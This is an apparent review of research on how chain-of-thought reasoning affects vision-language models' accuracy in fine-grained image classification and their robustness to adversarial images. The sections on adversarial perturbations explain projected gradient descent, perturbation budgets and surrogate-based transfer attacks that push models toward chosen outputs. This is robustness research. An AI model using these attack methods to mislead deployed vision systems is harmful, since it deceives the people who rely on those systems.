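# How inference-time reasoning affects the accuracy and adversarial robustness of vision-language models

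## How vision-language models classify images, reason and are attacked

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. Asked what a photograph shows, a VLM can name the object immediately or write out its reasoning first. Reasoning first uses more inference-time compute, which is the computation spent while answering. The survey *From Perception to Reasoning* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that written reasoning has brought language models notable gains in arithmetic, commonsense and logic. Researchers have since asked whether it makes VLMs more accurate on ordinary photographs and harder to fool with manipulated ones.

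The language model inside a VLM receives only the vectors that a vision encoder has computed from the image, however long it reasons. More reasoning might help it find something in those vectors that a quick answer misses. For example, it could recall how two similar birds differ and then check for the difference. But reasoning might also make the answer worse. *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) hypothesizes that a chain of reasoning that begins with a wrong description of a part or texture tends to reinforce the error instead of returning to the image.

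In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found that many attacks on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini succeeded less often as the models reasoned for longer, in some cases almost never. This improvement came without adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked inputs. Most of their attacks used text, however, and McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that the benefit fades when the attacker uses a model's gradients or attacks through the image. One would expect reasoning to help little against an attack on the image, because the attack corrupts the vectors before the model has written a word, so every step of reasoning starts from bad evidence.

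### From an image to a label

Most VLMs consist of a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM that is simple enough to follow from input to output.

Suppose the photograph shows a goldfinch. Software scales it to 336 × 336 pixels, and the vision encoder divides it into 576 squares of 14 × 14 pixels, 24 along each side. *Script* (2025), a paper on discarding unnecessary visual tokens, also reports 576 visual tokens per image for LLaVA-1.5. The encoder turns each square into a vector, a list of numbers that also depends on the content of the other squares. LLaVA-1.5 takes its encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors.

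The connector converts these vectors into a form that the language model can use. In the original LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the connector was a single matrix W. It multiplied the encoder's vectors Z by W, and the language model received the result, H = W · Z. Each vector in H had the same length as a word's vector. LLaVA-1.5 replaces the matrix with a small two-layer network.

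The language model then processes the 576 visual tokens in one sequence with the words of the prompt. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the same arrangement in Qwen2.5-VL, a later open model, where image vectors sit in the context like those of any other token and the language model attends to image and text together. The language model uses this sequence to compute a probability for every possible next token, emits one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. A VLM therefore names a class such as "goldfinch" by generating it as ordinary text, whereas a conventional image classifier scores each class on a fixed list.

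Newer models keep this design but change the details. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) explains that the model groups neighbouring image vectors before passing them on, because long sequences require a lot of computation. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes its successor, whose connector compresses each 2 × 2 block of vectors into one visual token. Qwen3-VL also takes vectors from three depths of the encoder and adds them into the first three layers of the language model, which gives the language model low-level visual detail as well as the encoder's final output.

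This architecture limits what reasoning can do, because the chain of reasoning depends on the picture only through the visual tokens and cannot contain visual information that they lack. If the encoder has lost the colour of a finch's wing bar, generating more text cannot restore it. A system that crops the picture and encodes the crop afresh escapes this limit because it obtains new tokens. Otherwise, reasoning can only make better use of the existing tokens, together with what the language model knows about finches. How much this can help is an empirical question. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Ghosal and colleagues in which models did significantly better on visual reasoning tasks when given more accurate and structured descriptions of what was in the picture. At least for those tasks, a good part of the difficulty was in perception.

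### Task formats

Since a VLM answers in free text, somebody has to decide which answers count as correct, and different studies decide differently.

In open-ended naming, the format closest to everyday use, the model says what it sees and the experimenter compares the answer with the true label. The required level of detail is unclear. *Rethinking VLMs and LLMs for Image Classification* (2024) gives the example of a model that answers "tree" when the correct label is elm, oak or willow. The scoring method can also make a large difference. In *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* (2024), GPT-4 scored 0.1% on Stanford Cars, a set of photographs of car models, when it had to name the car freely, and 58.2% when the prompt listed the candidate classes. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) attribute that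 study's weak open-ended results to string matching, which accepts an answer only if it contains the class name. They instead used a text encoder to turn the answer into a vector and chose the class name with the nearest vector. With this scoring, the open model LLaVA-OneVision reached 62.0% in free naming on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, against 43.4% when it had to choose from the full list of classes.

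In multiple choice, the prompt lists options that include the true label, and the score depends largely on how many wrong options there are and how similar they are to the true label. Kisel and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the same 625 ImageNet photographs with different sets of options. It scored 99.6% with four options when the three wrong ones were drawn at random, 90.7% when the wrong options were ones that another classifier tends to confuse with the true label, and 74.7% when the prompt listed all 1,000 classes.

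When the prompt contains a long list of classes, models sometimes answer with a label that is not on the list. With 1,000 classes in the prompt, LLaVA-OneVision did so on 26.8% of images and InternVL3.5 on 0.9%. If the experimenter counts these answers as wrong, the score partly measures how well the model follows the prompt. Mapping them to the nearest class name raised LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy by 9.3 points and InternVL3.5's by 0.2. A prompt that asks for reasoning steps also changes the form of the final answer, so accuracy can rise or fall without any change in what the model recognises.

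McDonald and colleagues compared models' answers with and without reasoning on clean and attacked images. Their smaller models chose from 30 options, the true label and 29 others drawn at random, while their larger models chose from all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They used the harder format to bring the larger models' clean scores down to the range of the smaller models' scores. On the same 200 clean images, without reasoning, LLaVA-1.5 scored 69.5% with 30 options and Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 57.0% with 1,000. Because the formats differ, these scores don't show that LLaVA-1.5, the older and much smaller model, is the better classifier.

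Yes/no questions, such as whether the picture contains a dog, are the coarsest format. Guessing gets half of them right if the two answers are equally common, compared with 25% for four options, 3.3% for 30 and 0.1% for 1,000. A score of 55% is therefore barely above chance on yes/no questions but well above it in the other formats.

The format also changes how hard it is to attack the model. Suppose an attacker alters an image of a goldfinch so that it looks to the model like a siskin, another small finch. With 1,000 classes, the model may well answer "siskin" and be wrong. With 30 random options, "siskin" is probably not among them, so "goldfinch" remains the closest match and the attack doesn't lower the score. The reasoning gain is the comparison that remains valid despite these difficulties. It is accuracy with reasoning minus accuracy with direct answering, measured for the same model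 on the same images in the same format.

### Direct answers and written reasoning

In direct answering, the first tokens that the model writes are the answer. McDonald and colleagues allowed five tokens for it. In chain of thought (CoT), the model writes reasoning steps before the answer, usually because the prompt asks for them, and the same experiments allowed 500 tokens. A formula close to the one that Zhu and colleagues give shows what changes. Let r stand for a chain of reasoning. Then

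P(answer | image, question) = Σᵣ P(r | image, question) × P(answer | r, image, question)

where the sum runs over all chains that the model could write. In practice it usually writes one. If that chain notes the yellow wing bar, the second factor shifts towards "goldfinch". If it records a wing bar that is not there, the second factor shifts just as readily towards the wrong bird. The image appears in both factors, so the model can in principle correct a faulty chain by attending to the visual tokens again when it answers. Whether it does so in practice is a matter for experiment.

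CoT prompting works without further training, whereas a reasoning model has been trained to reason, usually by reinforcement learning that rewards chains ending in correct answers. The Qwen team released Qwen3-VL in thinking and non-thinking variants, with separate final stages of training. The training recipe in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* includes fine-tuning on long chains of thought, imitation of stronger models and reinforcement learning. Comparing two such variants therefore mixes the effect of writing out reasoning with the effect of different training. Other developers put both modes into one set of weights. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes EXAONE-4.0, a language model family from LG that learns chat and explicit reasoning jointly. An experimenter can turn reasoning on or off in such a model while keeping everything else the same.

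A VLM with reasoning switched on may not finish its reasoning. *You Only Think Once* (2026) tested VLMs with switchable reasoning on mathematics problems with pictures and found that the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 did worse with reasoning than without it. Many of its chains never reached an answer. Those that did were correct 62.2% of the time, so the paper concludes that the score fell because chains failed to stop, not because the deduction was faulty. That inference is a little generous, since the problems on which a chain finishes are probably the easier ones. But the paper also found that switching to direct answering when a chain stalled recovered a large share of the lost problems, which supports the same conclusion. Moving information from the text of a problem into its diagram nearly doubled the number of unfinished chains, because the model repeatedly re-inspected ambiguous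 visual details. The effect may be smaller in classification, since naming an object rarely needs a long derivation, but the results still show that a low score with reasoning can come from chains hitting a token limit.

To measure how accuracy changes with the amount of reasoning, researchers need to control that amount, but models do not reliably follow a prompt that asks for, say, 1,000 tokens. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced budget forcing, which controls the number of reasoning tokens from outside the model. When the reasoning reaches the chosen maximum, the software inserts the marker that ends the reasoning phase, and the model has to give its current best answer. When the model is about to end its reasoning too early, the software suppresses that marker and appends the word "Wait", after which the model continues and often rechecks its work.

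Budget forcing raised the score of Muennighoff and colleagues' text-only model on AIME 2024, a 30-problem mathematics competition, from 50% to 57%, or two more problems solved. The score then levelled off, and suppressing the end marker too many times sent the model into repetitive loops. They class budget forcing as sequential scaling, in which later computation builds on earlier computation, and contrast it with parallel scaling, such as majority voting over independent answers.

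### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed so that a model makes a mistake about the image but a person notices nothing wrong. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Pang et al., 2023) describes an attack by what the attacker knows, what they want and how much they may change the image.

The perturbation budget ε is the largest change that the attack may make to any pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so researchers write ε as a fraction of 255. A budget of 16/255, about 6% of the range, lets the attack change a value of 100 to anything from 84 to 116. The attack may change every pixel at once, raising some values and lowering others. Budgets vary considerably between experiments. McDonald and colleagues used 16/255 in some and 64/255, about a quarter of the range, in others. At the larger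 budget, the changes may be visible.

The standard way to find a perturbation is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker first chooses a loss L, a number that grows as the model's output gets closer to what the attacker wants, for instance as the true label becomes less probable. The attacker runs the image through the model and computes the gradient of L with respect to every pixel value, which gives the direction in which each value should move. Every value then takes a small step of size α in its direction, and the procedure clips any value that has strayed beyond ε back to the limit:

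x_new = clip_ε( x_old + α · sign(∇L) )

The attacker repeats this step many times, up to 300 in one experiment by McDonald and colleagues. *Improving Deep Learning Model Robustness Against Adversarial Attack* (2022) describes PGD as a multi-step version of the fast gradient sign method, an older attack that takes one step.

PGD needs gradients, and computing them requires access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target's weights and can compute how each pixel affects the answer through the encoder, the connector and the language model. Companies do not publish the weights of most commercial models, so attackers use transfer attacks, in which they compute the perturbation on other models, called surrogates, and try the result on the target. Zhao and colleagues used public encoders such as CLIP as surrogates. They picked a sentence they wanted the target to produce and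 ran PGD, within the budget, to bring the encoder's vector for the image as close as possible to its vector for the sentence. They did not use the target's language model in this computation. Attack-Bard, the source of the 200 pictures above, was also made with surrogates. Its photographs were perturbed against several models at once, with ε = 16/255, to fool Google's chatbot Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V.

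Transfer attacks are realistic and make models easier to compare because every model receives the same images. However, their failures are harder to interpret than those of white-box attacks. Zhao and colleagues note that a transfer attack's effect depends heavily on how similar the surrogate and target models are, so a model may withstand a transferred image because it is robust or merely because its encoder differs from the ones the attacker used. A white-box attacker optimizes the image against the target model itself, so resisting the attack is much better evidence of robustness, provided that the attacker tried hard enough.

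Attackers also differ in whether they aim for any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular output (a targeted attack). Adversarial accuracy is the share of attacked images that the model still gets right. If every attacked image counts, the success rate of an untargeted attack is 100% minus adversarial accuracy. The success rate of a targeted attack can be much lower than that, because other wrong answers don't count as successes. For example, if a model gives the attacker's chosen word on 10% of images and some other wrong answer on 40%, the attack success rate is 10% and adversarial accuracy is 50%.

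### Two senses of "more robust"

Even when the attack and the format are fixed, the claim that reasoning makes a model more robust can mean either that the model is more accurate under attack or that the attack lowers its accuracy by less. Suppose that a hypothetical VLM answers 70% of unaltered images and 40% of attacked ones correctly when it answers directly, and 80% and 50% when it reasons first. Reasoning makes this model more robust in the first sense, because its accuracy under attack rises by 10 points. It doesn't in the second, because the attack still lowers accuracy by 30 points. Reasoning has improved the model's recognition in general without giving it any specific protection against the perturbation.

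The measurements that McDonald and colleagues made on LLaVA-1.5 with 30 options show that the two senses can even point in opposite directions.

| Source | Way of answering | Clean accuracy (%) | Adversarial accuracy (%) | Points lost to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | Direct | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| Invented example | With reasoning | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| McDonald and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 | Direct | 69.5 | 38.0 | 31.5 |
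| McDonald and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 | With CoT | 82.0 | 44.5 | 37.5 |

Chain of thought raised LLaVA-1.5's adversarial accuracy by 6.5 points, or 13 of the 200 images, which was not statistically significant by the study's threshold. It raised clean accuracy by 12.5 points, so the drop in accuracy caused by the attack grew by 6 points. Whether this counts as a gain or a loss in robustness depends on whether robustness is measured by adversarial accuracy or by the size of that drop.

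The two senses are related arithmetically. The reduction in points lost to the attack equals the reasoning gain on attacked images minus the reasoning gain on clean ones, which is 10 − 10 = 0 in the invented case and 6.5 − 12.5 = −6 for LLaVA-1.5. Someone running a classifier that strangers may attack will care mostly about adversarial accuracy. Finding out whether reasoning counteracts the perturbation requires this difference, and therefore clean scores from the same model in the same format.

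The difference between clean and attacked accuracy can mislead when the task is easy. A model that already classifies 97% of clean images correctly can gain at most 3 points on them, while its accuracy on attacked images has much more room to rise. Any general improvement in recognition will then shrink the difference and look like a defence.

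## Fine-grained classification: direct answers against step-by-step answers

Fine-grained classification means telling apart classes that look very similar, such as two variants of an airliner or two breeds of terrier. Jie Zhu, Yiyang Su and Xiaoming Liu found in *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (January 2026) that models usually did worse at this task when they reasoned first. Written reasoning seems well suited to the task because the classes differ in a few details, which a chain of thought can work through one at a time. They named the effect the "Cost of Thinking" and concluded that the length of the reasoning is the key factor.

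### Accuracy before any training

Zhu, Su and Liu used four standard photograph collections covering 100 aircraft variants, 102 kinds of flower, 196 car models and 37 breeds of cat and dog. The models had to name the class without a list of options. Both prompts told the model what kind of thing the image contained and asked for its name. The direct prompt asked for only the final answer, with no explanation or special formatting. The chain-of-thought (CoT) prompt asked the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its final answer between another.

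The experiment used both prompts on five open VLMs with 2 to 8 billion parameters, none of which was a reasoning model. The table shows each model's reasoning gain in percentage points. The last column also gives, in brackets, the average accuracy with direct answering and then with CoT.

| Model | Aircraft | Flowers | Cars | Pets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | −1.6 | −0.9 | −25.8 | +10.0 | −4.6 (60.5 → 55.9) |
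| Qwen2-VL-7B | −11.2 | −4.7 | −7.4 | +9.7 | −3.4 (61.2 → 57.8) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −12.3 | −14.8 | −6.1 | +9.9 | −5.9 (57.7 → 51.8) |
| InternVL2.5-8B | −1.9 | −7.2 | −1.6 | +2.3 | −2.1 (28.9 → 26.8) |
| InternVL3-8B | +0.3 | −13.1 | −5.7 | +5.2 | −3.4 (29.3 → 25.9) |

CoT lowers average accuracy for every model, by between 2.1 and 5.9 points. In Zhu, Su and Liu's table, it lowers accuracy in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset and raises it in six, which contradicts their claim that CoT consistently lowers accuracy across all the datasets. One of the six is InternVL3-8B's rise of 0.3 points on aircraft, which is too small to be meaningful. The other five are on the pet dataset, where every model did better with CoT and the three Qwen models gained about ten points each. Qwen2-VL-2B, for example, rose from 56.4% to 66.4%. With 3,669 test photographs, chance could produce a difference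 of about two points, but not ten.

The averages therefore combine large effects in opposite directions and depend a lot on which datasets are included. Without the pet images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's loss from reasoning grows from 5.9 to 11.1 points. Without the car images, Qwen2-VL-2B gains 2.5 points from reasoning instead of losing 4.6.

The study also included a reasoning model, R1-OneVision-7B-RL, which wrote out its reasoning even when the prompt asked for only the answer. It therefore has no direct-answer score, and its gain from reasoning is unknown. It averaged 54.8%, with the best result of any model on pets (68.8%) and flowers (59.2%) but a poor one on cars (49.3%).

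### Why pets might be different

Zhu, Su and Liu do not explain the result on pets. One possible explanation is the wording of the question, which asks for "the species of the pet". The literal answer is "dog" or "cat", but the correct label is a breed. A model that has to answer at once may well say "dog", while one that first describes the coat and ears is more likely to name a breed. This explanation fits the effect of fine-tuning on just four photographs per breed, which raised the accuracy of Qwen2-VL-2B's direct answers from 56.4% to 87.6%. Such a large gain from 148 photographs is more plausible if the model already knew most of the 37 breeds and mainly had to learn to answer with a breed.

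The scoring rule might explain the largest loss in the table, Qwen2-VL-2B's fall of 25.8 points on cars. The study counts a CoT answer as correct if it contains the label or the label contains it, so "Dodge Dakota" counts for "2007 Dodge Dakota Club Cab", and so would "Dodge" alone. The paper is less explicit about direct answers, which it describes as evaluated directly, but 82.6% from such a small model suggests that the rule was lenient there too. GPT-4 got 0.1% on the same photographs under strict matching, as the previous section noted. *To Think or Not To Think* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) left cars out of its free-naming test because the model could hardly ever give the right year.

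Under a lenient rule, a detailed answer is more likely to be marked wrong than a short one. If reasoning leads the model to write "2009 Dodge Dakota", and neither that answer nor the label contains the other, the answer is marked wrong even though the model has recognised the car as well as before. Reasoning would then help on pets and hurt on cars because it makes answers more specific. Checking the models' raw answers could confirm or refute this conjecture. It can't fully explain the result on cars, because Li and colleagues found that reasoning reduced accuracy on cars by a sizeable amount even when the prompt listed the exact names to choose from.

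### Differences that are hard to put into words

Pet breeds may also differ from one another in ways that are easier to describe. The idea that reasoning in words can worsen a judgement about appearance comes from psychology. In a 1990 experiment, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler showed people a face, had some of them describe it in words, and later asked everyone to pick it out from several others. Those who had described it did worse. Psychologists call this verbal overshadowing. They have found it for other things that people perceive but struggle to describe, though not for things that are easy to put into words, such as a spoken statement.

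In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) used findings like this one to look for tasks on which CoT would hurt models. For the face task, they generated 500 problems, each showing the model one face and five candidates, one of which was the same person. All the faces in a problem matched in race, gender, age group, eye colour, hair colour, hair length and hair type, so a description of these attributes fitted every candidate equally well.

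All six VLMs scored lower with CoT. GPT-4o fell from 64.0% to 51.2%, Gemini 1.5 Pro from 66.0% to 54.6%, and Claude 3 Opus from 44.0% to 29.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell only from 97.8% to 94.8%, but that more than doubled its errors. The two InternVL2 models scored below the 20% expected from guessing, often because they answered that all the pictures showed the same person. The larger one's drop was not statistically significant. To check whether the models did worse simply because they lost track of which picture was which, Liu and colleagues asked them whether two pictures showed the same person, and accuracy still fell.

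The parallel with fine-grained classification is plausible for aircraft. Two variants of an airliner may differ mainly in proportions, so the description "a white twin-engine jet with a swept tail" fits both. Dog breeds differ in ways that are easy to describe, such as drooping ears or a curly coat. Flowers fit the pattern less well. Field guides describe them in words at least as successfully as they describe dogs, yet CoT lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on flowers by 14.8 points. Perhaps a model of this size has learned the vocabulary of dog breeds better than that of botany, but the experiments do not test this.

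In another, text-only task, Liu and colleagues found that the content of the reasoning also matters. The model had to learn the labels of ten vehicles over repeated passes, with feedback after each guess. One feature predicted the label for eight of the ten, while the number plate identified every vehicle exactly. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes to get all ten right when it answered directly, and 12.5 with CoT. Its accuracy with CoT levelled off at about eight out of ten, as one would expect if it kept reasoning from the rule with two exceptions. CoT did as well as direct answering when the prompt firmly told the model to match number plates, so the harm came from reasoning about the wrong feature.

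Liu and colleagues adapted six tasks on which deliberation worsens people's performance, but CoT consistently worsened the models' performance on only three. On one of the others, which required judging whether two statements contradict each other, CoT raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.2% to 93.9% on the largest set of problems. Still, the effect of deliberation on people predicts better than chance where CoT will hurt models. Liu and colleagues drew 100,000 random samples from 378 published comparisons of CoT with direct answering, and no sample showed as large an average loss as their six tasks.

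### Does longer reasoning cause the loss?

A model might lose accuracy with CoT because it was never trained on the format, in which case training should remove the loss. Zhu, Su and Liu tested this in three training experiments, all using Qwen2-VL-2B and four photographs per class (400 in total for aircraft, 408 for flowers, 784 for cars and 148 for pets).

The first experiment used reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT). The model writes several responses to the same image, a rule gives each response a reward, and training makes the better responses more probable. The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), judges each response against the others in its group:

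Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward of response i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive Aᵢ more likely and those with a negative Aᵢ less likely. The model received one point for using the tags correctly and one for a final answer that contained the right label.

Accuracy rose during this training while the reasoning shrank. On all four datasets, responses soon became shorter than the untrained model's and stayed short, which Zhu, Su and Liu call reasoning collapse. This rules out the idea that the model only needed practice to use long reasoning well, at least with this amount of training. It doesn't show that long reasoning does harm. Zhu, Su and Liu acknowledge that the reward gives no credit for reasoning, so the model may drop it for that reason alone. They also cut responses off at 256 tokens,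 which may have further encouraged short responses, since a response that ends before its final answer gets no points.

To test whether longer reasoning reduces accuracy, they added a third reward, which the model received only if its reasoning fell within a set range of lengths. They trained separate versions with ranges from 0–20 up to 60–80 characters. Accuracy declined on all four datasets as the required length increased. In ordinary use, hard images can cause both long reasoning and wrong answers. Using the reward to set the length removes that explanation, which makes this the most informative of the three experiments.

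The lengths, however, are tiny. The limits are in characters, so the shortest range has room for "Looks like a beagle." and the longest for about a dozen words, such as "The coat is long and golden, and the ears hang down beside the face." The experiment compares almost no reasoning with one sentence of reasoning, so it provides little evidence about chains of several hundred tokens. The model is also rewarded for length regardless of content, so it can earn the reward by padding. A response of 60 to 80 characters is also harder to produce than one below 20, since the model can meet the lower limit by writing almost nothing. Some of the decline may come from the added difficulty of hitting the target length.

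In the remaining experiment, Zhu, Su and Liu tested whether better reasoning would help. They gave GPT-4o each training photograph with its correct label and had it write up to 100 words of reasoning leading to that label. They then used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model imitates given text instead of learning from rewards, to train one copy of Qwen2-VL-2B to produce the reasoning and the answer, and another to produce only the answer. For both copies they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

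The copy trained on answers alone averaged 80.2%, and the one trained on reasoning averaged 72.0%. Most of this gap comes from cars (80.0% against 52.3%). The difference was 4.4 points on aircraft and under half a point on flowers and pets. Training on good examples of reasoning did not improve accuracy on any dataset, but the evidence that it lowered accuracy comes from only two of the four.

The result also leaves open whether better reasoning by the model itself would help. GPT-4o was given the label before it wrote the reasoning, so its text justifies a known answer and need not show how to find one. A small model can learn to imitate such text without learning to detect the details described in it. Training on long text also has a drawback unrelated to reasoning at test time. When the text is 100 words long, the label is only a small part of what the model learns to reproduce, and Zhu,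 Su and Liu suggest that long reasoning dilutes the training signal.

### Reinforcement fine-tuning with and without reasoning

*Visual-RFT* (2025), an earlier paper, seems to point the other way. It applied GRPO to visual tasks with a prompt that asks for reasoning, and reported that accuracy on fine-grained classification rose by 24.3 points over the untrained model from about 100 training images, one per class. The method also did better than supervised fine-tuning. However, these results don't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the trained model both learned from rewards and reasoned.

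Zhu, Su and Liu separated the effect of reward learning from that of reasoning by running the *Visual-RFT* training once with a CoT prompt and once with a direct-answer prompt. The model scored 75.6% with reasoning and 75.8% without it on aircraft, and 95.7% and 95.8% on cars. The gains therefore came from reward learning, and reasoning added nothing. This agrees with the collapse in reasoning length, because a model that writes little before its answer is almost answering directly. Their comparison of training methods uses the untrained model's CoT score of 56.0% as the baseline, but the same model scored 60.5% when it answered directly, so part of any gain over that baseline only recovers the accuracy lost to the CoT prompt.

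Reward training also has limits when the model knows little about the subject. The supplement to *Visual-RFT* reports a test in which the model classified chest X-rays as normal, Covid-19 or pneumonia. The untrained model scored 32.3%, and training on one image per class raised this to 33.2%. Both versions called almost every healthy X-ray normal and recognised hardly any cases of Covid-19.

Li and colleagues made the most complete comparison of reward training with and without reasoning. In their Thinking-RFT, the model reasons before it answers and receives rewards for format and accuracy. In No-Thinking-RFT, the model is prompted to answer directly and receives one point if its output exactly matches the label. They trained Qwen2-VL-2B both ways on 11 datasets, with four images per class and a list of candidate names in the prompt.

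Averaged over the 11 datasets, the model scored 81.25% with reasoning and 84.39% without. Li and colleagues write that No-Thinking-RFT did better on ten datasets, but their table shows it ahead on nine, tied on aircraft and behind on pets. The largest gap was on cars, where the model scored 80.2% with reasoning and 92.5% without. A 7-billion-parameter version, tested on four of the datasets, averaged 77.3% with reasoning and 81.9% without. Training on ImageNet took 1,587 minutes with reasoning and 94 without.

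Pets are thus an exception in a second, independent study. In the list format, reasoning had an advantage of only 1.1 points, which is little to go on with a single random seed. But when Li and colleagues had the models name the pets freely, the model trained with reasoning scored 89.9% and the one trained without it 86.1%. Both models had already learned that the answer should be a breed, so the wording of the question can't explain this difference. When Li and colleagues trained on half the breeds and tested on both halves, however, training without reasoning did better. Reasoning therefore has an advantage on pets in some set-ups but not in all of them.

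Most of these differences mix two effects. Reasoning may interfere with learning during training or with answering at test time, and only the second bears on inference-time compute. Li and colleagues separated the two by taking a model trained with reasoning and inserting an empty thinking section at test time, so that it skipped the reasoning. On CVBench, a set of questions about counting, depth and spatial relations, this raised the 2-billion-parameter model's score from 70.4% to 71.7%. The same model trained without reasoning reached 76.8%. By this measure, 1.3 of the 6.4 points lost to reasoning were lost while answering and the rest during training. The 7-billion-parameter model scored highest when it was trained with reasoning and then skipped it, reaching 81.6%, compared with 80.7% when trained without reasoning.

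A similar test for classification used a prompt that told the trained model to answer immediately. On the dataset it had trained on, the model always did better when it reasoned as it had in training. On other datasets, it often did better when it skipped the reasoning, except on pets and aircraft. How much reasoning helps or hurts therefore depends in good part on whether the test data matches the training data.

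The smaller model's reasoning was often empty. In classification, the model typically stated that the photo showed a certain class and then gave that class as the answer. Such a sentence takes little time to generate, so answering all the ImageNet test questions took 30 minutes with reasoning and 26 without. Li and colleagues also trained a version that gave its answer before its reasons, so that the reasons could not influence the answer. With the larger model, this version averaged 80.9% on the four classification datasets, 3.6 points more than reasoning first and one point less than not reasoning.

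The same training method did make reasoning useful on tasks that required calculation. On MathVista, a collection of mathematics problems with pictures, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 64.6% after training with reasoning and 59.1% after training without it. A failure to teach the model to reason therefore does not fully explain the classification result. The smaller model did better without reasoning even on MathVista, and Li and colleagues tested nothing above 7 billion parameters, so larger models might also benefit from reasoning when classifying images. *Taxonomy-Aware Representation Alignment for Hierarchical Visual Recognition with Large Multimodal Models* (2026) nevertheless adopts training without reasoning for recognition at several levels of a classification, based on this evidence.

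### ReFine-RFT

Zhu, Su and Liu used their findings to develop a training method called ReFine-RFT. It rewards the model for keeping its reasoning to ten characters or fewer, about one word. It also replaces all-or-nothing grading with graded scores. A larger VLM scores how close the answer is to the label from 0 to 10, and a text encoder measures how similar the two are in meaning. An answer such as "thorn apple" can then earn partial credit when the label is the plant's Latin name.

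These rewards behave differently in training. The model soon learns to use the tags correctly, for example, after which nearly every response earns the format reward. Ordinary GRPO adds the rewards up and then compares the totals, so a reward with a wide spread can drown out the others. ReFine-RFT compares the responses on each reward separately and then adds up the results:

Aᵢ = Σₖ (rₖᵢ − mean(rₖ)) / std(rₖ)

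where rₖᵢ is the reward of type k for response i. Each type then carries similar weight. The table compares the outcome with *Visual-RFT*, using the same base model, four images per class and LoRA throughout.

| Training method | Aircraft | Flowers | Cars | Pets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Visual-RFT* | 75.6 | 74.1 | 95.7 | 86.0 | 82.9 |
| ReFine-RFT, direct prompt | 78.7 | 81.4 | 93.1 | 87.6 | 85.2 |
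| ReFine-RFT, CoT prompt | 79.3 | 81.0 | 97.1 | 88.6 | 86.5 |

The length limit accounts for some of the improvement. When Zhu, Su and Liu added the rewards one at a time, limiting the length raised accuracy on aircraft from 76.3% to 78.5%, and the final accuracy was 79.3%. On pets, it accounted for 0.7 points of a 1.8-point gain. The version with the CoT prompt scored slightly higher than the direct one, but with only ten characters of reasoning, it isn't really a CoT system.

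The results also look stronger on some datasets than they are, because ReFine-RFT gets credit for a name that matches only part of the label. A simple classifier trained on vectors from CLIP, the model that supplies LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder, has to pick the exact class. It scores well below ReFine-RFT on cars (86.7%) and aircraft (59.5%), but it is ahead on flowers (98.1% to 81.0%) and pets (93.1% to 88.6%), where labels are shorter and partial matches probably matter less.

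It is uncertain how far these findings apply to other images. Zhu, Su and Liu found the same decline with longer reasoning on VQA-RAD, a set of questions about medical scans, but they studied only fine-grained classification in detail and did not vary the quality of the reasoning during reward training. By contrast, CoT made LLaVA-1.5 more accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs, as the previous section showed. Zhu, Su and Liu suggest that reasoning hurts because it reinforces early errors and because the model attends less to the image as its own text accumulates. They varied how much the model writes and recorded whether the final answer was right, so their experiments cannot show where in the reasoning the answer goes wrong.

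## Where in a chain of reasoning accuracy is gained and lost

*More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (Tian, Zou and colleagues, 2025) tested where in their reasoning VLMs gain and lose accuracy by stopping them partway through and making them answer immediately. Accuracy rose early in the reasoning and then levelled off. On questions that depend heavily on visual detail, it fell before the end.

### Stopping the reasoning early

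The early decision method cuts a chain of reasoning at a comma, full stop or line break and prompts the model for its answer. Repeating this at points from 0% of the chain (direct answering) to 100% (full reasoning) gives a curve of accuracy against the share of reasoning completed. Early decision cuts every chain at the same relative points, whatever its length, whereas budget forcing sets the same number of tokens for every question.

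Tian and colleagues applied the method to three 7-billion-parameter reasoning models, R1-OneVision, VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1. Two of their four benchmarks, MathVerse and LogicVista, consist of mathematics and logic problems with pictures. The other two test vision more heavily. MMStar contains questions that a model cannot answer without the image, and HallusionBench contains illusions, charts and edited pictures designed to make models describe things that aren't there.

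Early reasoning substantially improved accuracy across the benchmarks. On MMStar and HallusionBench, however, accuracy fell more than 2 points from its peak by the end of the chain, which left full reasoning roughly level with direct answering. Two points on MMStar is 30 of its 1,500 questions. Some of the fall is probably chance, because picking the highest of several noisy measurements as the peak makes the decline look larger.

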